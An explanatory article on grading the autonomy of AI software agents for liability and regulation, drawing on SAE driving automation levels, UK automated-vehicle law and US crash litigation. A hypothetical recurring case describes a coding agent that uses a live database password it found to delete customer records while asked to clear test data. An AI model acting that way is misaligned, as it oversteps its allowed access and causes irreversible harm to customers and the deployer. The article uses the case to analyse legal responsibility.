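# Autonomy levels for software agents in liability and oversight rules

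## What an autonomy level is and what the law would use it for

An autonomy level is a grade on an ordered scale of how far a software agent acts without a person's involvement. The scale runs from agents that a person directs at every step to agents that work alone, with a person at most watching. Several researchers and policy bodies want courts and regulators to use these grades to help decide who pays when an agent causes harm and what precautions an agent needs before anyone deploys it. They take the idea largely from the levels of driving automation.

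### Software agents, tool calls and permissions

A software agent is a program built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent runs in a loop. It plans a step, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input, as *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) by the AI company Anthropic explains. Anthropic's example is an agent that files expenses from photos of business trip receipts. The agent transcribes each photo, pulls out the amount and the vendor, picks a category and submits the claim through the employer's expense system. If that system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, even though no programmer scripted that step.

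An agent acts through tool calls, such as running a command, sending an email or changing a file. The model only outputs a request for the call, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model. Some permissions are checked before the software acts on the request. In Anthropic's products, a user can set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so that the agent can read a calendar freely but has to ask before it sends an invitation. The accounts and passwords an agent uses also limit what it can do. An agent that logs in to a database through a read-only account cannot delete anything, whatever the model requests.

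Together these permissions determine the agent's reach, meaning the systems, data, money and people it can affect. Reach is different from autonomy. Anthropic notes that an agent on a laptop inside a company network has different data access, and different stakes, than the same agent on a personal phone.

In a hypothetical case, an online retailer uses a coding agent, which the programmer Willison (2026) defines as an agent that can write and execute code. An engineer asks it to remove unused test data. The agent finds a password in its working folder, searches the database for tables that look like unused test data, and writes and runs a command to delete them. But the password is for the live database, and the tables hold customer records. The company loses addresses and open orders, and some customers never receive what they paid for.

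Three parties were involved: the developer that built the agent, the company that put it into service (the deployer) and the engineer who gave it the task (the user). The severity of the loss depends on whether the deletion can be reversed. If there is a backup from an hour earlier, the company loses an afternoon, but otherwise the records are permanently lost. Most scales would put the agent's autonomy level near the top if it deleted the tables without asking, and much lower if the engineer first clicked "approve" on a long list of commands, even though the harm to customers would be the same.

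### The early scales of automation

Grading automation is much older than software agents. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels for remotely controlled underwater vehicles, from a person making every decision to a computer deciding everything and ignoring the person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and allows a system to have a different level of automation for each.

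At level 5 of the ten-level scale, the computer acts only if the person approves, while at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto, which is closer to supervision. Both levels describe a single decision. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that the original table covered "a single elemental decisive step", and that Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken it. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, some with approval and some without. One grade for the whole task combines steps that would each have had their own grade on the 1978 scale.

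### Two legal uses of a level

After an agent causes harm, a court would use its autonomy level as evidence of who controlled it at the time. The fullest proposal of this kind is *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface. It would leave liability largely with users at the lower levels and move it towards developers as users' control decreases. English law already allows evidence about autonomy to be considered. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued a non-binding statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It describes a developer or deployer as highly likely to be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. According to a passage in Pinsent Masons'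 *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, much will depend on "the level of autonomy and the degree of supervision". That passage treats autonomy as one fact to weigh among several, rather than as a numbered scale with legal consequences for each level.

A regulator would need to know an agent's autonomy level before anything went wrong, because agents above a certain level would need testing, logging, closer supervision or a licence. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers a version of this approach that organisations can apply to their own agents. It puts any agent at the highest of five autonomy levels directly into the highest of three risk tiers, where controls such as third-party validation apply.

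Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that decide between liability and rules set in advance: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the whole harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. In the deletion case, these factors give reasons to have both. The company knows its own databases far better than any regulator does, which favours liability. But a small developer might be unable to pay for a million lost records, and a customer who lost the price of a pair of shoes will probably not sue, and both of those favour rules set in advance.

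Interface proposes one scale for both purposes, but they require grading different things. A court can reconstruct what happened in a particular incident, while a regulator has to grade a product or, at best, a typical way of setting it up. If the coding agent ships with approval switched on and the company switched it off a week before the deletion, the regulator's grade correctly describes the product but not how the agent was running when the deletion happened.

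### Four kinds of liability

Negligence is causing foreseeable harm by failing to take reasonable care. In the United States, the claimant ordinarily has to prove a duty, a breach of it, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the breach and the injury (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023). Strict liability makes a party pay however careful it was. One form of it covers unusual activities that stay highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, 2024). Product liability makes commercial sellers strictly liable when a defect in a product's design, manufacture or accompanying information causes injury. Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong, most often an employer for an employee acting within the scope of the job.

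Negligence is the natural place to start in the deletion case, since a careful company might not have left the password to a live database within the agent's reach. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI system's autonomy can obscure the foreseeability that a negligence claim needs. That objection seems weaker here than elsewhere, because people were already deleting the wrong tables by mistake long before agents did. A bigger obstacle is that much of the company's loss is purely economic. The Congressional Research Service notes that American courts are less willing to hear negligence claims for such losses, which include lost revenue. A contract between the company and the developer may settle liability between them first. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the English statement treats contract as the main way to divide liability within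 an AI supply chain.

Strict liability for dangerous activities is a poor fit for software agents. Interface suggests that only agents at the top of its scale, and perhaps some one level below, might be dangerous enough to qualify. It would be odd to class tidying a database with running a chemical plant.

Product liability would probably not cover the company's loss. The European Union's new directive extends liability without fault to software (Council of the European Union, 2024), and member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law. But only natural persons can claim, and they can claim for lost data only if they do not use it for professional purposes, according to a European Parliament summary. The company therefore cannot use the directive to recover the value of its customer records. If the agent had wiped family photographs that customers stored with the company,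 those customers might have a claim. In England, strict product liability is likely to apply mainly where AI forms part of a physical product, Freshfields reports. In the United States, courts often refuse to class software as a product, according to *Operational Agency*.

Under vicarious liability, the company is liable for the engineer's carelessness in the usual way, but it is less clear whether anyone is liable for the agent as though it were an employee. Weil and colleagues think the doctrine could plausibly extend that far. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that an AI agent cannot itself owe a duty, so the duty has to move to someone else, such as the deployer. It also gives the test for vicarious liability as control over how the work is done, not only over the result. The same autonomy level can therefore count for or against liability, depending on the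 doctrine. More autonomy means less control over how the agent works, which weakens a vicarious claim against the deployer, but on the English taskforce's reasoning it makes the developer or deployer more likely to be liable.

### Five tests of a legally useful level

An autonomy level is useful to a court or a regulator if outsiders can verify it, it stays stable in use, it shows who could have prevented the harm, it rises with expected harm, and it is hard to game. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) applies similar criteria to another regulatory measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. It rates that measure high on external verification and difficulty of circumvention, but only medium on correlation with risk. Tests of what a model can do correlate somewhat better with risk but are easier for developers to circumvent. Autonomy levels may well face the same trade-off between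 tracking risk and resisting circumvention.

Verification depends on records. A customer whose order vanished cannot see whether the agent asked for approval, or what the engineer saw on the screen before agreeing. The company and the developer hold that information, and they are also the likely defendants. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that missing records, records that could have been altered, and selectively kept logs should count as evidence of a design defect, and can shift the burden of proof to whoever was best placed to preserve them. Such a rule would give companies a reason to keep logs, but it would not help a regulator who has to assign a grade before any log exists.

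An agent's autonomy level is unstable because much of its autonomy depends on its settings. An engineer can change "needs approval" to "always allow" in a few seconds, halfway through a task. The way people use agents also changes over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions between people and agents, found that its coding agent was working autonomously for longer than before. Liu and colleagues tell organisations to reassess an agent whenever its capabilities, tools or deployment change, which could mean every few weeks for an actively developed coding agent.

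Each of the three parties could have prevented the loss. The developer could have made the agent stop before any mass deletion, the company could have kept the live password out of the agent's reach, and the engineer could have named the tables. A high autonomy level would show that nobody approved the command, but not which party could have prevented the loss most easily. That question matters most for allocating liability, because the argument for shifting liability with autonomy is that liability then follows the power to prevent harm. Interface sorts the parties into only developers and users, and counts everyone who shapes the agent's functions as a developer. The company's decision about the password may have mattered most, but it doesn't clearly fit either category.

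For duties that apply before any harm occurs, the relation between autonomy level and expected harm matters more. Expected harm is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by its cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a coding agent deletes the wrong thing in one run out of 50. If it works without approval on a scratch copy of the database, where each mistake costs $100 to repair, the expected harm is $2 a run. If the same agent works on the live database, where a wrong deletion costs $500,000, and an engineer must approve every command and catches nine mistakes out of ten, the expected harm is $1,000 a run. The agent is 500 times as dangerous at the lower autonomy level because it can reach the live database. A regulator can still use a scale with such exceptions if higher levels are more dangerous on the whole. Liu and colleagues nonetheless score reach and reversibility separately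 from autonomy, and a high score on either is enough to put an agent in their top tier.

Gaming is the hardest of the five to judge in advance because it depends on what the law attaches to the level. Interface hopes that stricter treatment of the top level would lead developers to build in real control points, such as approval for payments, but adding prompts is easier. An agent that asks permission for every command gets a lower level and shifts responsibility towards the person who clicks. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. Interface also warns that if the highest level shields users from liability, they may carelessly deploy very autonomous agents because they believe someone else will pay for any harm.

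## How the driving automation levels work and why UK law did not adopt them

The levels of driving automation come from J3016, a document first issued in 2014 by SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts. The current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE largely adopted an earlier scale by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a sixth level at the top. Most people know the levels from a one-page chart, but the details that matter to lawyers are in the definitions of the full 41-page document.

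### Four questions and six levels

The levels divide up what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, accelerating, braking, signalling, planning manoeuvres, and watching for and reacting to other road users and obstacles. It excludes the choice of destination, route and departure time, which SAE treats as up to the user.

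A feature's level depends first on who steers and who controls the speed. If a person does both, the feature is level 0, even if the car can brake by itself in an emergency, because SAE counts only automation that works continuously. If the system does one of the two, such as when adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead, the feature is level 1.

If the system does both but the driver watches the road and responds to what happens there, the feature is at level 2. If the system does that too, the level depends on who responds after a failure or when the car is about to leave the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the feature. SAE calls this response the fallback and those conditions the operational design domain, which might be motorways in daylight below a certain speed, or one district of a city in dry weather. A feature that sometimes relies on a person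 for the fallback is at level 3.

A system that can always perform the fallback itself is at level 4 if its domain is limited and level 5 if it is not. A level 5 system may still be unable to operate in conditions that a typically skilled human driver could not drive in either, such as a flooded road.

| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and responds | Takes over on failure | Operational design domain |
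|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
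| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A level describes a feature, not a whole car. The same car might have a level 2 feature for motorways, a level 3 feature for traffic jams and a level 4 feature that parks it while the owner goes shopping. The level that applies at any moment depends on which feature is switched on.

SAE International calls the levels nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that the numbers name different divisions of labour without ranking them, because a higher number does not mean better engineering. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at level 4 for decades because barriers keep everything else out of their way, while a level 3 feature that copes with open roads and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE also rules out fractions such as level 2.5 and holds that an accurate description of a feature needs both the level and the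 operational design domain. A scale that ranks software agents from less to more autonomous therefore departs from the SAE model.

### The line between level 2 and level 3

Level 2 and level 3 features differ in what the person has to do. At level 2 the driver must supervise constantly, because the feature cannot recognise some events. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". A good level 2 feature can still feel identical to a level 3 feature from the driver's seat, because both steer and brake, and neither needs help for long stretches on a quiet motorway.

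At level 3 the person may look away, but SAE still expects them to be receptive. This is less demanding than monitoring, because someone can notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without listening for it. When a level 3 system reaches its limits, it issues a request to intervene, and it must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards.

The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most to the law because it changes whether anyone can fairly blame the person for not noticing something. The other steps change how much work the system does or what happens when it fails. The step from 2 to 3 also matters because people are bad at the passive monitoring that level 2 requires. A large body of research shows that passively monitoring a task is harder than doing it, and that people whose attention has drifted from the road can do little about an imminent collision.

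### A level records what the designer intended

Under J3016, the manufacturer assigns a feature's level based on its knowledge of the feature's design and development. J3016 contains no test for determining the level, and SAE states that no complete set of tests could conclusively verify it from outside.

Poor performance does not automatically change the level either. A level 5 feature stays at level 5 after meeting a road it cannot handle. SAE still classes a level 3 user who falls asleep as the person ready to take over. A prototype's level 4 feature is still level 4 even if a test driver supervises it throughout, because the level reflects the design of the eventual product.

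This makes sense for a shared engineering vocabulary, because nobody could use a level to explain what a feature was for if the level changed whenever someone fell asleep. SAE describes its levels as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative, and technical rather than legal". It adds that a feature is not unsafe merely because it falls short of the definition of level 4.

The same choices are awkward for a court or regulator. On the earlier tests for a legally useful level, J3016 does well on stability, because nothing that happens on the road changes a feature's level. But it does badly on outside verification, which makes the levels easier to game. A manufacturer that wants drivers to remain responsible can design a feature to need supervision and call it level 2, however well it drives.

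SAE also avoids the word "autonomous" because it thinks the word obscures how far a vehicle depends on outside help and implies that the vehicle can govern itself, which no driving system can do. People who grade the "autonomy" of software agents have borrowed the levels from SAE's document, even though SAE rejects the term.

### The Law Commissions' alternative

In 2018 the British government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two public bodies that recommend legal reforms, to review the law on automated vehicles. After three rounds of consultation, they published their report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022). It explains the SAE levels at length and uses several of SAE's concepts, including the dynamic driving task and the operational design domain, but it does not tie any recommendation to a level.

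The Commissions decided against using the levels mainly because, as SAE itself says, a level describes what a designer intended. They wanted a framework in which a public authority checks what the vehicle can do. They had also found that even people working in the field disagreed about what each level covered.

The border between levels 3 and 4 was another problem. It depends on whether the system can always reach what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. SAE allows this stop to be in the current lane. But a level 3 car may also stop in its lane if the person ignores a request to intervene. SAE calls that a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it towards the level. The two stops would look much the same from the car behind. The Commissions decided not to distinguish between the levels.

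The Law Commissions proposed a single threshold in place of six levels. A feature counts as self-driving if an authority is satisfied that it can drive safely and legally even when no one is monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. The Commissions acknowledged that the technology forms a continuum, and that a very good driver assistance feature may resemble a self-driving one. They argued for a sharp line because people "either pay attention or they do not". Once the law allows someone to stop watching, it cannot hold them responsible for what they fail to see.

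A self-driving feature may still ask the person in the driving seat to take over. The Commissions call such a request a transition demand, and they set three conditions for it:

- The signal must be clear and reach several senses, so that a deaf person who is looking away from the dashboard still notices it.
- The person must have enough time to work out what is happening on the road.
- The vehicle must reduce the danger if nobody responds, at the very least by coming to a controlled stop.

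How much time is enough remains uncertain. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least ten seconds, but the Commissions did not set a figure because the evidence was too limited. A substantial minority of respondents wanted a rule that a car must always leave the traffic lane before stopping. The Commissions declined to require this because, on motorways with no hard shoulder, it would demand more of the system than of a human driver.

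The Law Commissions' strictest rule concerns events that trigger no transition demand. SAE expects a level 3 user to notice an obvious vehicle failure, such as a burst tyre, and steer to the side of the road. German law requires the driver to take over when "obvious circumstances" call for it, and French law expects a response to emergency vehicles. The Commissions rejected all three approaches for self-driving features. Even fully attentive drivers often mishandle a burst tyre, and incidents involving tyre blow-outs killed 612 people in the United States in 2019. A user who had been reading email would probably do worse. The Commissions also feared that a list of events for users to handle would really be a list of things the system could not do, so that users would take the blame for its failures.

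The resulting threshold falls between SAE levels 3 and 4. A feature may rely on a person to respond to a transition demand, which level 4 does not allow, but it may not rely on them to notice burst tyres, as it could at level 3.

### Who is responsible once the car drives itself

The threshold would be of little use without rules about who takes on the driver's responsibilities. The Law Commissions proposed three new legal roles.

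The user-in-charge is the person in the driving seat while a self-driving feature is on. This person must be qualified and fit to drive, but cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, such as for speeding or running a red light. They keep the duties that don't involve steering or watching the road, such as insuring the car and making sure that children wear seat belts. They lose the immunity and become the driver again when they take control or when the time allowed by a transition demand runs out, even if they haven't touched the wheel. The Commissions also wanted to make it an offence, at least initially, for a user-in-charge to sleep.

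The authorised self-driving entity is the manufacturer or software developer that puts the vehicle forward for authorisation. It must show that it was closely involved in assessing the vehicle's safety and that it has enough money to organise a recall. If the vehicle breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, a regulator deals with this company and can penalise it.

For features that need nobody in the driving seat, the Commissions proposed a licensed operator, an organisation that oversees the journey. Its staff respond when a vehicle has a collision or meets a problem it cannot solve.

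Because of the operator's role, the Commissions had to decide what counts as monitoring from a distance. They first suggested that a vehicle could be self-driving even if someone watched it continuously on a screen. Many respondents found it odd that watching from inside the car would disqualify a vehicle but watching from an office would not, and the Commissions changed their minds. Under the final report, a person who stands ready to brake remotely is driving remotely, while a person who responds to the vehicle's occasional requests is only assisting it. For example, an assistant might look through the car's cameras and agree that it can mount the pavement slowly to let an ambulance through.

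Compensation works separately. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victims of a crash caused by a self-driving car, and the victims do not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

### What Parliament enacted and how much is in force

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* follows the Commissions' scheme closely. Under the self-driving test in section 1, the vehicle's designers must have intended a feature to let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be capable of doing so safely and legally. An SAE level records only the designers' intention, so it covers only half of the test. The Act also ties the test to particular locations and circumstances, so a car may pass the test on motorways but fail it in town.

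Parliament used the word "autonomously" in the legislation against the Commissions' advice, but defined it. A vehicle travels autonomously when its own equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". The Commissions' recommendation did not contain that last phrase, though it fits the distinction they drew between remote driving and remote assistance. On a natural reading, a vehicle would still be travelling autonomously if a remote assistant looked at a camera feed to answer a question, but not if the assistant was watching the feed ready to brake.

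The Act also kept the new roles. Its section 6 deals with authorised self-driving entities. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that each authorisation must specify whether a feature works with or without a user-in-charge.

Parliament went further than the Commissions in setting how safe automated vehicles must be. Of the 89 respondents who answered the Commissions' question on this, 24 preferred "safer than the average human driver", 22 preferred "as safe as a competent and careful driver", and most of the rest wanted something else. The Commissions concluded that the choice was political and left it to ministers. The Act requires ministers to frame their safety principles so that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard is higher than the average driver's, because the average includes people who drive tired or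 drunk.

Most of this is not yet operating. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) says much of the framework still needs secondary legislation, the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act. Permits for automated passenger services became available on 15 May 2026. From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a vehicle to the public as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" unless the government has authorised or listed it as able to drive itself. In June 2026, Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted that the government had not yet listed any vehicle under the 2018 Act. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026), the government expects the full framework by late 2027.

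The safety principles were still a draft in the summer of 2026. In its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport proposed ten, such as responding to hazards proactively and operating only within the limits of the design. It rejected a numerical target, partly because British trials will be too small for some time to show statistically whether a fleet meets one. The principles do not cover how the car hands control back to a person, which the department has left to other parts of the framework. The department has also yet to consult on the details of authorisation, so the government has not settled how long a user-in-charge gets to take over.

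London's first robotaxi service shows that the automation level of driving software does not determine who is legally responsible for a journey. Uber and the driving software company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026, with a licensed driver in every car. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the companies used the older licensing route for private hire vehicles, under which the driver must be ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the whole journey, even while the software is driving. At the time, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the new permit process. If Wayve designed its software as a level 4 feature, it is at level 4 under J3016 on every one of those trips, even though the driver is legally responsible.

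### What carries over to software

Some of this has a close equivalent in software. Steering and braking correspond to tool calls, and watching the road corresponds to supervision. However, a driver can see the same road as the car's cameras, while someone supervising an agent mostly sees commands and their output. In the deletion case described earlier, an engineer who watched every line might have seen a well-formed command to delete the wrong tables.

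A software agent can often give a person more time to take over than a car can. At 70 miles an hour a car travels about 300 metres in ten seconds, so a level 3 system cannot wait long for the driver to respond. A coding agent that stops to ask a question can often wait until the next morning, but the engineer may have to make sense of two hundred earlier steps before answering.

When an agent asks for approval, the engineer agrees to one action and the agent then carries on. This is closer to a remote assistant agreeing that a car may mount the pavement than to a transition demand. The Law Commissions were willing to call such a car self-driving. By the same reasoning, an agent that occasionally asks for approval would still be acting on its own between requests, and the important question would be whether it is safe during that time, which could not be judged by counting the requests.

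The operational design domain also has a rough counterpart in an agent's permissions. A login that works only on test databases restricts an agent much as a map boundary restricts a robotaxi, and it would have prevented the deletion. But an operational design domain describes where a feature works properly, while permissions describe what an agent can reach. Ordinary software can check which database an agent is connected to, but it is much harder to check whether anyone still needs the data in it. A car manufacturer also sets the domain for its own feature, whereas the company that deploys an agent often sets the permissions, long after the developer has finished testing.

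The fallback carries over less well. For a car, stopping somewhere reasonably safe is the right response on almost every trip. If the retailer's agent halts halfway through moving customer accounts to a new payment system, some customers may be in both systems and pay twice, while others may be in neither and unable to order. Database transactions partly solve this problem. They group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, which means an agent that halts partway leaves the database as it was. But a transaction cannot recall an email or a payment to another company, and in such cases the safest response may be to finish the job or take further steps to reverse it.

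Stopping a car also carries risks. The Law Commissions accepted that some stops would be illegal or would endanger other road users. But a manufacturer can design and test a small set of stopping manoeuvres that its cars can use on every journey. The safe place for an agent to stop depends on the task, which the developer may never have seen.

The biggest gap is that J3016 excludes the choice of destination from the driving task. It can do so because an address gives the car almost all the information it needs about where the passenger wants to be. An agent told to "remove unused test data" still has to choose which tables to delete. That choice is more like choosing a destination than like steering, and it was the choice that caused the harm. SAE acknowledges that a robotaxi fleet may automate some choices of route and even destination, within purposes that its operator sets, but those choices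 do not affect the level. A scale for agents that copied the driving levels would therefore not account for how specific the instructions were.

Human drivers also provide a standard for judging automated driving. SAE defines level 5 by what a typically skilled driver can manage, and the Act refers to a careful and competent driver. Britain has long experience of testing drivers, and the Department for Transport reports that two government agencies have already adapted the driving examiners' framework to automated vehicles. A software agent might do a bookkeeper's work one day and a database administrator's the next, so any definition of a level 5 agent that refers to a typically skilled person must specify the skill.

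A threshold like the one in the Act could still work for narrow agents. A regulator could plausibly test whether an agent that files expense claims up to a fixed amount in one company's system is safe when nobody is watching. An equivalent test is hard to imagine for an agent that can run any command on a computer.

The legal roles may be the most useful part to borrow. The authorised self-driving entity resembles the developer, the licensed operator resembles the deployer, and the user-in-charge resembles the person who gives the agent its task. This gives the deployer a separate role, which Interface's proposal lacks because it distinguishes only between developers and users. The retailer, as operator, would be responsible for leaving a live password within the agent's reach. The engineer would keep duties comparable to the user-in-charge's duties over insurance and seat belts, such as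 checking that a backup exists, but would not be responsible for each tool call. But the British scheme gives the user-in-charge that immunity only because an authority has checked that the car is safe with nobody watching. Giving the engineer the same immunity without a similar check on the agent would remove the only person watching it and add no other safeguard.

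## Where the driving levels failed to track danger on the road

Britain kept the levels out of its legislation, but some American states wrote them into their rules for testing automated vehicles. American prosecutors and juries have dealt with fatal crashes involving features at different levels. In these cases the level was a poor guide to how dangerous a vehicle was and to who was blamed.

### California's level 3 threshold

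California requires companies to get a permit before testing automated vehicles on public roads, but only for features at level 3 and above. Tesla declared its driver-assistance packages, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving, to be level 2, so it needed no testing permit for either, even while ordinary owners were testing unfinished versions of Full Self-Driving on city streets.

In *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes*, Koopman (2022) describes a "Level 2 loophole" that lets a company put immature software on the road and avoid oversight by claiming that the person behind the wheel makes it a driver-assistance feature. He objected to a Pennsylvania bill that covered only levels 3 to 5, and gave Full Self-Driving as his example. He wanted the bill to cover any pre-production feature that controls the steering and needs a test driver.

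J3016 partly supports him, since a test driver's presence does not lower a prototype's level. But the manufacturer chooses the level, and a regulator who doubts that choice has little evidence beyond the company's other statements. From May 2021, Tesla advertised a system meant to complete whole trips, short or long, while the person behind the wheel did nothing, which, read literally, describes level 4.

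The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) treated this claim as false advertising. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. That December the department ruled that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. The judge had proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. The department put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would take effect.

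In February 2026, the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had dropped "Autopilot" from its Californian marketing and would keep its licences. Tesla had already renamed its other package "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

The department's case depended on Tesla's cars not being autonomous. It stated that they could not operate as autonomous vehicles when the advertisements appeared and "cannot now". On the same premise, they do not need a testing permit. Tesla changed its wording, and the case did not require the department to decide whether the software was safe enough to test on public roads. Federal oversight was also limited. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told Congress that this kind of technology was "essentially unregulated" in the United States, apart from possible recalls for egregious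 problems.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber described the car as level 4. Because the software was still under development, a safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over when it went wrong.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The operator was looking at her phone, and the Board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators badly and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when automation usually works.

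Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser felony and avoided jail. In JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*, Koopman and the law professor William Widen compare her case with that of a Tesla owner who pleaded no contest over deaths in California while Autopilot was on. Uber's car was at level 4 and the Tesla was at level 2, yet prosecutors in both cases argued that the person was ultimately responsible for safety.

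The level 4 label described a product that Uber had not finished building. On the night of the crash, safety depended on one person watching the road through long, uneventful periods, as it does at level 2. A regulator who took "level 4" to mean that the car could drive safely without supervision would have badly underestimated the danger.

### How long people need to take over

A level 3 feature is safe only if it gives the person enough time to take over, and the time people need varies widely. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured this time in simulated motorway driving, issuing takeover requests at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. EE World reports that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening, and that they took longer if they had been busy with another task.

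At 70 miles an hour, the fastest of these drivers would have covered about 60 metres before taking over and the slowest about 800. The slowest took more than twice the United Nations' ten-second minimum. Some of that delay was probably harmless, since a driver who sees an empty road has no reason to hurry. People also tend to respond faster on real roads than in simulators. But even after taking over, drivers can need 15 seconds or more before they watch the road as they would in ordinary driving.

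Eriksson and Stanton conclude that designers should allow for the full range of times drivers take to resume control, not just the average. A car that gives every driver ten seconds to take over is at level 3, and so is one that gives 30, although the second is much safer for a slow driver.

It also leaves open who is liable if the car crashes during the handover. Widen and Koopman point out that a court could hold a level 3 driver responsible even while the system is driving, because a manufacturer cannot set criminal law through an owner's manual. A car might also request a takeover too late for anyone to avoid the crash.

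### Benavides v. Tesla

In the *Benavides* case, a jury considered how much legal weight a level 2 label carries. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot would go no faster than 45 miles an hour on that road, but he had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was badly injured.

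The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists the facts both sides accepted before trial. Autopilot was a level 2 system, which requires the driver to watch the road. The driver, McGee, could have avoided the crash or made it less severe by doing so. He admitted that noticing stop signs was his job, not the car's.

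Other facts in the order were less favorable to Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. The parties disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he had owned the car. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed Autopilot. Tesla's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on an unlit two-lane road where people often walked.

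After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that makers of level 2 systems restrict them to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattention. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, later criticised Autopilot's "mismatch of weak usage controls and high control authority", meaning that the car did so much of the driving that people relaxed, and the design did too little to keep them alert. A feature with strict driver monitoring and one with hardly any can both be classified as level 2.

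In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jury valued the pain and suffering of Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million. Tesla's share of that was about $19.5 million, and it also owed Angulo $23.1 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

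The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had software that blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Juries give no reasons for verdicts of this kind, but Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) takes this one as a sign that the jury accepted the complaints about unsuitable roads and weak monitoring. It also mentions suggestions at the trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash, which may help explain the punitive award.

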